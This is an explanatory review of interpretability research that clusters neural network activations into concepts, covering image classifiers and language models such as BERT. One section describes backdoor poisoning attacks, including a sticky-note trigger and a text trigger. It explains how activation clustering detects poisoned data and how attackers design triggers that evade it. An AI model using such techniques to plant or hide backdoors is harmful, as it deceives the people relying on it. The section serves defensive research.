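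Even unscaled contributions can be misleading when they cancel out. Suppose two hidden units are always equally active and have outgoing weights of 10 and −10. Activity of (0.1, 0.1) gives contributions of (1, −1), and activity of (0.9, 0.9) gives (9, −9). The two pairs of contributions are far apart, but each adds up to 0, so the output is the same. Adding up the contributions solves this problem, but the sum is the total input to the output unit, before any bias, and no longer shows how the hidden layer produced that input.

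### Moving activity from one cluster to another

A causal test can show whether the network uses the difference between two clusters. Removing a cluster is harder than removing a unit, because a cluster is not a physical part. Van Gelder makes a similar point about descriptions in terms of activation space. A mechanic can remove a car engine's carburettor but not its revolutions per minute.

Shea suggests subtracting from each activation vector the part that lies in the direction of the chosen cluster. He predicts that the network should then do no better than chance on inputs from that cluster, while its answers to other inputs should stay mostly the same. If a vector combines several basic clusters, only one element should disappear. For example, if the network treated an input as hairy, docile and a pet, it might now treat it as just hairy and a pet. Shea does not report an experiment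 testing these predictions.

In the animal example, this procedure would damage both clusters. Subtracting the direction of the bird cluster's centre, (0.9, 0.5), lowers all four outputs to about 0.30 or less, so the network would wrongly answer "no" for the bat as well as the sparrow. This happens because both centres have the same activity on unit 2, which determines the answer, and the subtraction removes much of it.

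A more precise test is to shift a vector by the difference between the two centres, here (0.8, 0). This moves the cat's vector to the penguin's position, and the output stays at 0.27. Raising unit 2 by 0.2 instead keeps the vector in the mammal cluster but changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The radical version of Shea's proposal predicts the opposite, that only moves between clusters affect the output.

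Shea also predicts that researchers can delete hidden units without loss if the units play no significant part in any cluster. In the example, unit 2 does nothing to separate the clusters, but fixing it at its average of 0.5 makes every output 0.5. Deleting unit 1, which separates the clusters completely, does not change the outputs.

Shea cites a 1989 study by Mozer and Smolensky to support the prediction. They deleted the least relevant hidden units and retrained the network, and this encouraged solutions that worked on new inputs. But they chose the units by their relevance to performance, not by their role in clusters. Their result therefore supports measuring a unit's effect on the output, whether or not clusters are involved.

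Clusters can pass a causal test even if the grouping itself doesn't matter. If the output changes gradually along the line between two cluster centres, shifting a vector from one centre to the other will change the answer even though the network doesn't treat the two groups as distinct kinds. Better evidence would be an output that hardly changes when a vector moves within a cluster but changes sharply when it moves between clusters. A state machine extracted from a recurrent network is exact under a similar condition.

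McCloskey's objection still holds for networks that nobody has analysed. A cluster tree alone does not answer it, because the network may not use the groups in the tree. Clark was right that the theory comes after the network, but a tree supplies only candidate categories for that theory. Shea's premise that a network can treat vectors similarly only if they are close together is false, but most of Shea's theory of content does not depend on it. The theory does need a fifth condition, that moving a vector from one cluster to another must change the output in the way one would predict from the clusters' meanings. The bird cluster would fail this condition, no matter how well it sorts the animals.

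## Image networks: maps of activations, visual concepts and poisoned data

Testing whether a network uses its clusters is easier with image classifiers, because a researcher can paste an object into a photograph or cover part of it and run the network again. Three methods from 2018 and 2019 group the activations of image classifiers, one to map what a layer responds to, one to find the visual concepts behind a class, and one to catch training images that an attacker has altered. In experiments on altered images, the researchers know which ones they changed, so they can measure how accurately the clusters separate those images from the rest. Later work has corrected or replaced much of each method.

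### A map of a million activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the hidden layers of InceptionV1. This network won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "fireboat" and "great white shark". It is a convolutional network, which applies the same hidden units to many overlapping patches of an image, so each layer produces hundreds of activation vectors per image. An activation atlas takes five steps:

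1. Run a million training images through the network and keep the activation vector of one random patch from each.
2. Place the vectors on a plane with UMAP, a procedure that tries to put similar vectors near one another.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, generate an image that would produce it, by adjusting the image step by step until the network's activity comes close to the average.
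5. Label each cell with the class it most supports.

The last step adds up the units' contributions to each class's score, as in contribution analysis, but replaces each unit's outgoing weight with the rate at which the score rises with that unit's activity. The result is exact in the last hidden layer and approximate in earlier ones.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually changes into beaches and open water, with lakes and oceans mixed together. Sand and water are separate in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar", but in the last layer a single cell combines them. In a middle layer, cells for windows, cranes and water support "fireboat", but the window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly.

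### What the map distorts

A plane cannot preserve the distances in a layer with hundreds of units. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, compared with 513 in a space with 512 dimensions. UMAP preserves only some of the local structure, so a wide gap on the map may not be wide in activation space. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but warned that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in activation space.

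Averaging adds another distortion. If half the vectors in a cell lie near (1, 0) and half near (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), a pattern that none of the images produced. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means centres, which should be closer to real activations, but preferred the grid because its images looked better and were easier to interpret, and because a grid lets the viewer zoom in. These are good reasons for choosing a display, but an image can be easy to interpret without accurately representing the layer.

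The atlas also depends on the layout procedure's settings and the grid size. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### Pasting in a baseball

The most persuasive evidence for the atlas comes from predictions about the network's mistakes. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", they found a pattern on the shark side that also strongly supported "baseball". They suspected that the network was using the same feature for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should make the network classify it as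 a great white shark.

A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". Similarly, a feature for steam locomotives seemed to help the network recognise the metal air tanks of scuba divers. Noodles shifted the answer from "frying pan" towards "wok", though less effectively.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten pasted pictures for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The network's answer changed to the predicted class in about two out of five images, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check whether the pictures worked only by covering part of the original object.

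These are causal tests, and the researchers would not have thought of baseballs without the atlas. But they picked the comparisons by hand, tested only one network and noted that many comparisons reveal no such weakness. The tests also provide little evidence about the grouping itself, because the prediction came from the classes that a pattern supports, and these can be calculated for a single activation vector without any map. The noodles may also have worked simply because the training images showed them more often in woks than in frying pans.

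Carter and colleagues regretted that the atlas hides how the network combines features. They thought matrix factorisation, which splits each vector into a sum of parts, might help. Later research has gone in this direction. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to extract concepts from large vision models, and cites a study that had applied them to InceptionV1.

### Concepts from pieces of images

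An atlas covers a whole layer, and the viewer has to decide what each region means for a given class. Automated concept-based explanation (ACE) starts from one class and looks for recurring parts of its images. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied ACE to Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

For each class, ACE takes 50 images and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, their parts and textures. It feeds every segment to the network as a separate image, records the activations in a late layer and clusters them using k-means with *k* = 25. It then keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few images. This leaves at most 1,000 of the original 7,250 segments.

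ACE measures a cluster's influence on the class with TCAV, a score that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A simple classifier learns to separate the cluster's activation vectors from those of random images, which gives a direction in activation space. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class. It does not reflect the size of the increase, so a cluster whose direction slightly raises the class score for every image gets a higher TCAV score than one whose direction greatly raises it for half of them.

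Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on 30 people. Participants who saw six segments, one from a different concept, found the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They preferred a set of segments from one cluster to a random set from the same class 95.6% of the time. When participants described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

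The clusters are therefore easy to recognise, although ACE had already discarded every segment far from a centre. People agreed less on what the clusters showed. For one cluster, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters if the network responds to only one of these.

### Adding and deleting concepts

To test whether the network uses the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues assigned the segments of 1,000 new images to the nearest concepts, then removed concepts, starting with the most important. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. It recovered about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the top five. They repeated both tests with the concepts in random and reverse order for comparison. This checks the ranking but does not fully separate importance from size,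 since removing a concept that covers more of the image would also reduce accuracy more.

In another test, they scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts on a blank background. The network correctly classified more than 80% of these jumbled images for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. (The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%.) For these classes, the network often does not need the parts to be arranged correctly.

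ACE also revealed a shortcut. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 basketball training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey. The cluster reflects the training data, as Thornton would expect, but the influence score also shows that the network relies on this regularity.

The method has trouble determining how many concepts there are. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similar scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network treats them differently or whether they should have been one cluster.

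### From clusters to sums of parts

k-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if it shows both fur and grass. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes ACE and its successors as versions of one procedure, which approximates an activation vector *a* by a weighted sum of concept vectors:

*a* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + ... + *u*ₖ*v*ₖ

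In k-means, one of the weights *u* is 1 and the rest are 0. Principal component analysis usually gives every weight a positive or negative value. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows several nonzero weights but none below 0, so a segment could be 0.6 fur and 0.4 grass.

ICE and CRAFT, two successors of ACE, use this factorisation. But both methods fit the concept vectors only to rebuild the activations closely, which does not guarantee the same output from the network. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *FACE* with images that a network had classified perfectly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximations, the network recognised only 40% of the trains. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for any change in the network's predictions.

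They compared the four methods on two image collections. The insertion score is roughly the average accuracy as the researchers add concepts back, most important first. The deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as they remove them. Higher is better for both:

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
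| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

ACE does worst on three of the four measures, but ICE scores lowest for deletion on ImageNet, so dropping k-means alone did not improve every result.

It is less clear that FACE leads because of its penalty. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the gap between the original and rebuilt predictions was 0.302 at every penalty weight from 10⁻²⁵ (practically no penalty) to 10⁻⁵, and larger at every higher weight. The starting values of the factorisation mattered a great deal. For the class "golf", calculating them from the data instead of choosing them at random raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. However, Bhusal and colleagues report that a moderate penalty clearly improved both scores with a different network.

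ACE is still used despite its weaknesses. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applied it to networks that diagnose plant diseases.

### Catching poisoned training data

Nobody knows the correct list of concepts for "basketball", so researchers can test ACE only indirectly. Backdoor attacks provide a clearer standard. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label, for example by putting a sticky note on pictures of stop signs and labeling them as speed limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign.

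Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the network gives genuine and poisoned speed-limit images the same label for different reasons, and that its hidden activations should therefore differ. They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer. For each label separately, they reduced the activation vectors to ten dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means.

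When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the split sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Calling every image clean would have scored about 90%. Clustering the raw pixels scored 58.6%, so the separation came from the network and was not obvious in the images. The method also sorted traffic signs and film reviews without error. The trigger in the reviews was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

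Chen and colleagues then merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. k-means again isolated the poisoned images, with 99.9% accuracy, rather than separating the genuine digits from one another. The researchers suggest that this is because the network had to distinguish 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other. If they are right, the clusters reflect the distinctions the network had to learn to predict the training labels.

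### Choosing the suspicious group

k-means splits a clean class in two as well, so the method needs a rule for deciding whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three. The first removes a group from the training data, trains a new network without it and classifies the removed images. The score is the number that receive their own label divided by the number that receive the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison. The second rule checks whether one group is much smaller than the other, and the third uses the silhouette score. Across ten classes, the results were:

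| Measure | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 3.54 to 315.5 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Share of images in the smaller group | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Reclassification is the most reliable rule, but it requires training another network. The size rule barely works here, and the silhouette ranges overlap. Reclassification also tests how a network classifies the images in a cluster, rather than relying only on the clusters' geometry.

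After finding the poisoned digits, the researchers corrected their labels and continued training. This cut the error rates for the digits from about a third to under 2%, which confirms that the flagged images had caused the backdoor.

### When the groups do not separate

These results did not hold for more varied attacks. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested activation clustering against 22 kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When all poisoned images received the same label, the method caught at least 90% of them in six of eight attacks and none in the other two. One of those two adds triggers only to images already in the target class, so their labels are correct. When the poisoned images of each class received the next class's label, or a random one, the method never caught more than 0.7% of them.

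The next-class scheme cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues had used it for their digits. Hou and colleagues found that how well poisoned and clean images separate depends on the layer. In one of these attacks, the two were clearly separated in the early and middle layers but not in the deeper ones. Chen and colleagues had looked only at the last layer.

In the next-class attacks, the method flagged about 10% of the clean images, which is roughly the number in a single class. It may have separated the two groups in that class and then flagged the wrong one. Either the clustering or the rule for choosing a group could therefore have caused the 0% detection rate.

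Hou and colleagues' method, FLARE, detects poisoned images by combining unusual activity from many layers. It leaves out the last few layers if they split the clean images into separate groups, then sorts the images into two clusters and flags the more compact one as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 80.5% and 100% of the poisoned images in every attack, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27%.

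Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found a failure that probably lies in the rule for choosing a group. Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The attacker gives every poisoned image the same label:

| Images | Poisoned share of all training images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images caught |
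|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images, so poisoning 10% of the whole set doubles the target class, and neither the clean nor the poisoned group is small. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the two groups. Reclassification does not depend on group size and might have caught the poisoned images.

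The method can also flag clean data. Tamang trained five networks that differed only in their random starting point on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, and the method flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images for two of them and none for the other three. Hou and colleagues report 7.31% for the same data. Some of the flagged images may still form real groups, such as a visually distinct kind of image within a class.

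### Triggers and ordinary features

An attacker who knows about the method can also design triggers that leave no separate cluster. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists triggers that differ from image to image and poisoned images whose activations resemble those of clean images. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), even a trigger as simple as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images leaves the poisoned and clean activations poorly separated.

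Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the correct labels unchanged. The network then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. An attacker may not need to alter the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". The baseball that changed a classification from whale to shark worked in a similar way.

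The right answer in these experiments therefore depends on who put a pattern into the data, which hidden activations do not show. A cluster can correctly group images that share a feature and still be a false alarm. Khaddaj and colleagues instead base their detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the network's output on other images that contain it. This measure of influence does not require the images to form a cluster.

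## Language models: clusters of word representations as concepts

To study language models, researchers cluster the vectors of words in sentences, rather than those of image pieces, and again treat the clusters as concepts. The basic procedure is still Elman's, but Elman had only 29 words and had written the sentence templates himself, so he could easily see what the words in a branch had in common. A language model yields thousands of clusters from ordinary text. Researchers have used human annotators, lists of linguistic categories and other language models to work out what these clusters mean.

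Most language models are transformers, which start with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from other words in the text, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

### A thousand clusters per layer

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the method to BERT, a 2018 Google language model with 12 layers of 768 units each. They started with 250,000 sentences of news text, about five million words. Hierarchical clustering needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words, words that appeared only once and words that appeared more than ten times. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They then clustered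 each layer's vectors separately with Ward linkage and cut each tree into 1,000 clusters.

They chose this number of clusters by hand because the elbow method and the silhouette score gave unreliable results. They looked for a number that avoided both very large clusters and many clusters with fewer than five different words. The choice affects what counts as a concept. In BERT's last layer, decimal numbers in percentages form one cluster, and those in sums of money form its neighbour in the tree. A higher cut would have merged the two into a single concept, "decimal number".

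Three annotators then judged whether each of 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer was meaningful, based on its words and the sentences they came from. The final count was 243 meaningful clusters (87.1%). The annotators' agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If about 87% of all answers were "yes", two annotators would have given the same answer about 91% of the time. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) formed a meaningful group with their neighbour in the tree.

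The annotators made up labels as they worked, and those in later rounds could see the labels from earlier ones. They produced 174 labels, 152 of them about meaning. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling platform, which also suggests labels based on standard linguistic categories. These aids save time, but shared suggestions can make annotators agree more than they otherwise would. The 87% would be more informative next to a figure for random groups of words, as in the comparison Ghorbani and colleagues made with image segments.

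Some clusters followed distinctions that standard categories lack, such as land, sea and flying animals. One combined words for female relatives, such as "Granny" and "Aunt", with jobs such as "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contained "housekeeping" from a gender-neutral headline about good housekeeping in a benefits office. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned to associate these jobs with women, and warned that a loan decision should not depend on such associations. The cluster is a reason to look for bias, but it does not show that any prediction depends on the association. To test that, a researcher could change a loan applicant's name or job title and compare the model's answers.

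Clusters can also guide an analysis of single units. In a preliminary experiment, Dalvi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could identify the words in a category. They needed 74 units for names of people in general but only 19 for a cluster of Muslim names.

### Matching clusters to known categories

Because labelling by hand is expensive, Dalvi and colleagues did it only for the last layer. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, automated the comparison and applied it to every layer of seven models. Their procedure, ConceptX, labels every word with categories such as its part of speech, its suffix and its group in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. A cluster matches a category if at least 90% of its words belong to it. (The formula in the paper divides by the size of the category instead of the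 cluster, apparently by mistake.)

On average across layers, 47.2% of BERT's clusters matched at least one category. The other models ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, which was trained on many languages. Results were similar with other numbers of clusters and a different sample of news text. XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks despite its lower match rate, so a higher rate does not indicate a better model.

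In the lowest layers, clusters tended to share letters or suffixes, or to match dictionary groups such as words for family relations. Matches with parts of speech and other grammatical categories were most common around layers 8 to 10. This makes sense because dictionary groups and the first vectors in a transformer don't depend on context, whereas the part of speech of a word such as "play" depends on the sentence. In the last layers, no type of category consistently dominated. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that these layers are shaped more by the model's training task.

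Some of the clusters in the lowest layers may not require any training. Suppose each word piece has a random vector, any two of these vectors are a distance *D* apart, and a word is represented by the average of its pieces' vectors. Two words of two pieces each are then *D*/2 apart if they share one piece and about 0.71*D* apart if they share none. Clustering would therefore group words by shared pieces, an effect similar to the averaging artefact that Plate pointed out to Elman. Sajjad and colleagues also attribute the spelling clusters to word pieces. Models for many languages split words into more pieces, which helps explain XLM-R's high score. But it does not obviously explain why the clusters of another multilingual model, mBERT, also matched parts of speech unusually well (38.9% of them in its best layer).

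Many of the unmatched clusters combined several categories, such as places and the adjectives derived from them. Sajjad and colleagues could describe most of them with a combination of three categories, but this is a much looser standard because a list of three alternatives fits many more groups of words than a single category.

### Explaining a single prediction

These clusters describe a layer but do not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used them for this purpose. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution, has four steps:

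1. Cluster the hidden vectors of the training texts, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
2. Find the words in a new text that mattered most for the model's answer.
3. Assign the vectors of these words to clusters.
4. Show the user the clusters, with a short summary by ChatGPT.

The second step uses integrated gradients. It moves from an input of all zeros to the real input in 500 small steps, and at each step measures how quickly the score for the model's answer changes with each input number. Each input number's contribution is its value in the real input multiplied by the average of its measured rates. The method adds up the contributions for each word and keeps the top words that together account for half of the total.

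For the third step, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to assign vectors to clusters. Dalvi and colleagues had found that choosing the cluster with the nearest average was inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes. Yu and colleagues tested the classifier on vectors whose cluster they already knew. In the last layer of a BERT model trained on film reviews, it picked the right cluster 68% of the time, and the right one was among its top five 94% of the time. In about a third of cases, the user may therefore see a different cluster from the one the clustering procedure would have given.

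BERT classifies a text by adding a special marker to it and using the marker's vector in the last layer. For film reviews, the marker was also the most important "word" in that layer, so the user sees other reviews whose markers fall in the same cluster.

In one example, BERT classified a negative review as positive. The review fell in a cluster of mixed opinions, including "manages to charm" and "never quite lives up to its promise", and ChatGPT found no clear relation between them. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding", BERT's answer changed to "negative" and the review moved to a different cluster, which ChatGPT summarised as negative opinions and criticism. (The paper's appendix gives the new answer as "positive", apparently by mistake.) In this case, the mixed cluster was a useful sign that the original answer might be wrong.

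The example also shows how closely clusters in the last layer follow the answer. Yu and colleagues counted a cluster as having one sentiment if at least 90% of its members came from reviews with the same label. There were 400 clusters per layer:

| Layer | BERT: one sentiment | BERT: mixed | RoBERTa: one sentiment | RoBERTa: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 350 | 45 | 355 |
| 6 | 57 | 343 | 46 | 354 |
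| 8 | 49 | 351 | 141 | 259 |
| 10 | 156 | 244 | 375 | 25 |
| 12 | 311 | 89 | 380 | 20 |

A negative cluster in the last layer therefore adds little information beyond the model's answer, unless it also shows what kind of criticism its reviews share.

A cluster can also have a clear theme that the task does not require. Yu and colleagues gave the same sentence to two models trained to identify parts of speech, and both labeled one of its words correctly. In XLM-R, that word fell in a large cluster with many terms from finance and economics, while in RoBERTa it fell in a small cluster of mostly units of measurement. Identifying the part of speech requires neither theme, so a user who takes the theme as the reason for the answer could be mistaken.

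The summaries add another source of error. In one sentence, BERT labelled "deputy" as a noun although it was used as an adjective. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which would help explain the mistake, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns. When the researchers told ChatGPT the model's answer, it justified that answer whether or not it was right, so they left the answer out of the instructions.

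### Subtracting a cluster

To test whether a model uses a cluster, Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster's average vector from the marker's vector in the last layer of RoBERTa. They compared this with subtracting random vectors of the same length:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers changed | Answers changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
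| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

There is a simpler explanation for why the first two results look strong. If a vector lies close to its cluster's average, subtracting the average leaves almost nothing. The model would then give nearly the same answer to every text, and in a balanced task with two possible answers, about half of the answers would change. This does not explain the small effect in the third task, where Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts.

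The random vectors are also a weak comparison. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so subtracting it removes almost nothing that the model uses. Subtracting the average of a different cluster would be a better test of whether the chosen cluster matters.

Four people also rated the explanations for 50 test texts. (The appendix gives 100 texts and three annotators.) They found that the cluster helped them understand the answer in 44 cases and hindered them in none. They found ChatGPT's summary helpful in 17 cases, neutral in 29 and a hindrance in 4. Only one of the 22 summaries for wrong answers helped.

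In a second study, the annotators compared the method with integrated gradients alone and with another concept-based method. On average, they ranked it equal to or better than both for 89% of the texts. But they saw this method's clusters from three layers, and explanations from only one layer for each of the other methods. Also, in both studies, people said only whether they found an explanation useful, not whether they could use it to predict what the model would do.

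### Learning a codebook

Two later methods replace clustering with vector quantisation, which represents many vectors by a short list of standard ones, called a codebook. In the earlier example of four points, the two k-means centres could serve as a codebook. The entry (0.85, 0.15) would stand for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), with an error of 0.07 for each.

The new methods learn the codebook along with two small networks. An encoder adjusts each activation vector, and the nearest codebook entry replaces the result. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the original activity. Training reduces

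loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *β*‖*z* − *e*‖²

where *h* is the activity to reconstruct, *ĥ* is the decoder's attempt, *z* is the encoder's output and *e* is the codebook entry that replaces it. The first term favours codes that preserve information, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the entries. The entries move as k-means centres do, but gradually, one batch of data at a time. All the words assigned to one entry count as one concept.

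The main advantage over hierarchical clustering is scale. With 500,000 words and 400 entries, one pass through the data requires 200 million comparisons, while hierarchical clustering has to deal with about 125 billion pairs. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, from February 2026, Yu and colleagues measured the difference on vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model from Alibaba:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
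|---|---|---|
| Codebook, 500,000 words | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| k-means, 500,000 words | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering, 100,000 words | 3.5 hours | – |
| Hierarchical clustering, 200,000 words | – | 229 GB |

Hierarchical clustering failed on anything larger. The codebook was no faster than k-means, and its lower memory use is less of an advantage than it seems, because some versions of k-means also process data in batches. Both k-means and the codebook assign each vector to the nearest entry, which Dalvi and colleagues had found works poorly for the irregular clusters in BERT. Unlike k-means, the codebook method has an encoder that can reshape the space to some extent before the assignment.

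### Codes that connect two layers

The earlier of the two methods, from June 2025, uses two layers. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the decoder to reconstruct a higher layer from both the codes and the original vectors of a lower one. In BERT and RoBERTa, it reconstructed layer 12 from layer 8.

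A word's code depended on its context. In film reviews, RoBERTa's vector for "entertainment" was assigned to one entry in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the words assigned to the first entry, 91% came from negative reviews, while 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive ones.

To test the concepts, Garg and colleagues found the most important word in each text and removed the direction of its codebook entry, *v*, from the vector *h* for the whole text:

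*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

This is essentially the test that Shea had proposed for clusters. They measured the effect with a probe, a small classifier that they had trained on the unchanged vectors. The test therefore shows what a separate classifier can read from the lower layer, not how the language model's own answer changes. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes the removal of other learned concepts as a comparison. The table gives the probe's accuracy in some of the settings:

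| Model and texts | Nothing removed | Random direction | Other codebook entries | Chosen entry | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% | 62.7% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen, news | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

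Removing the chosen entry did more damage than removing other entries in 8 of 9 settings, so the effect is partly specific to the concept. But removing other entries often did considerable damage too, which comparisons with random directions would not have shown. The codebook lowered accuracy more than hierarchical clustering did in 8 of 12 settings and less in the other 4, including all 3 settings for Meta's Llama 2.

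The vectors still contain information about sentiment even in the most dramatic result, 5.9% accuracy for film reviews. Guessing would give about 50%, and reversing all of the probe's answers would give 94%. The removal appears to push most vectors across the boundary between positive and negative. Suppose the probe classifies a vector as positive if its first number is larger than its second. Removing the direction (2, 0.5) from the positive vector (2, 1) leaves (−0.12, 0.47), which the probe classifies as negative. Low accuracy therefore shows that the direction affects the probe's answers, but not that removing it erased the concept.

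### Guessing the model's answer

Garg and colleagues also gave fourteen annotators a harder task than rating explanations. The annotators saw only the words of a concept and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. They were correct 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with hierarchical clustering, which is close to chance.

The low figure for clustering does not necessarily conflict with the favourable ratings in the 2024 study. The annotators in that study also saw the review and the model's answer, and the clusters included some from the last layer. The clusters in the guessing task probably came from layer 8, where most clusters mix the two sentiments. The codebook may have had an advantage because its training also used layer 12. The guessing task was also small, with all the annotators judging the same 19 reviews, so the difference of 24 percentage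 points amounts to about five reviews.

Even with clustering, the annotators agreed moderately (kappa 0.59). They often read the same sentiment into a cluster, but that sentiment frequently differed from the model's prediction. Agreement about what a cluster means is therefore weak evidence that the cluster explains a prediction.

The model classified a favourable review as negative, and one of the codebook's concepts may explain why. The review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando. The concept contained words such as "fake", "parody" and "ripped", so the model may have associated "imitation" with criticism. A simple check would be to replace that word in the review.

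### How much better is a codebook?

In the 2026 study, Yu and colleagues used a single layer, the last one, and removed concepts with the same formula. They measured the effect on the language model's own confidence in its answer, which is more direct than using a probe. The codebook had the largest effect in 7 of 12 settings and k-means in the other 5. Some of the changes in confidence were:

| Model and texts | Codebook | k-means | Hierarchical clustering |
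|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Llama 2, news | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
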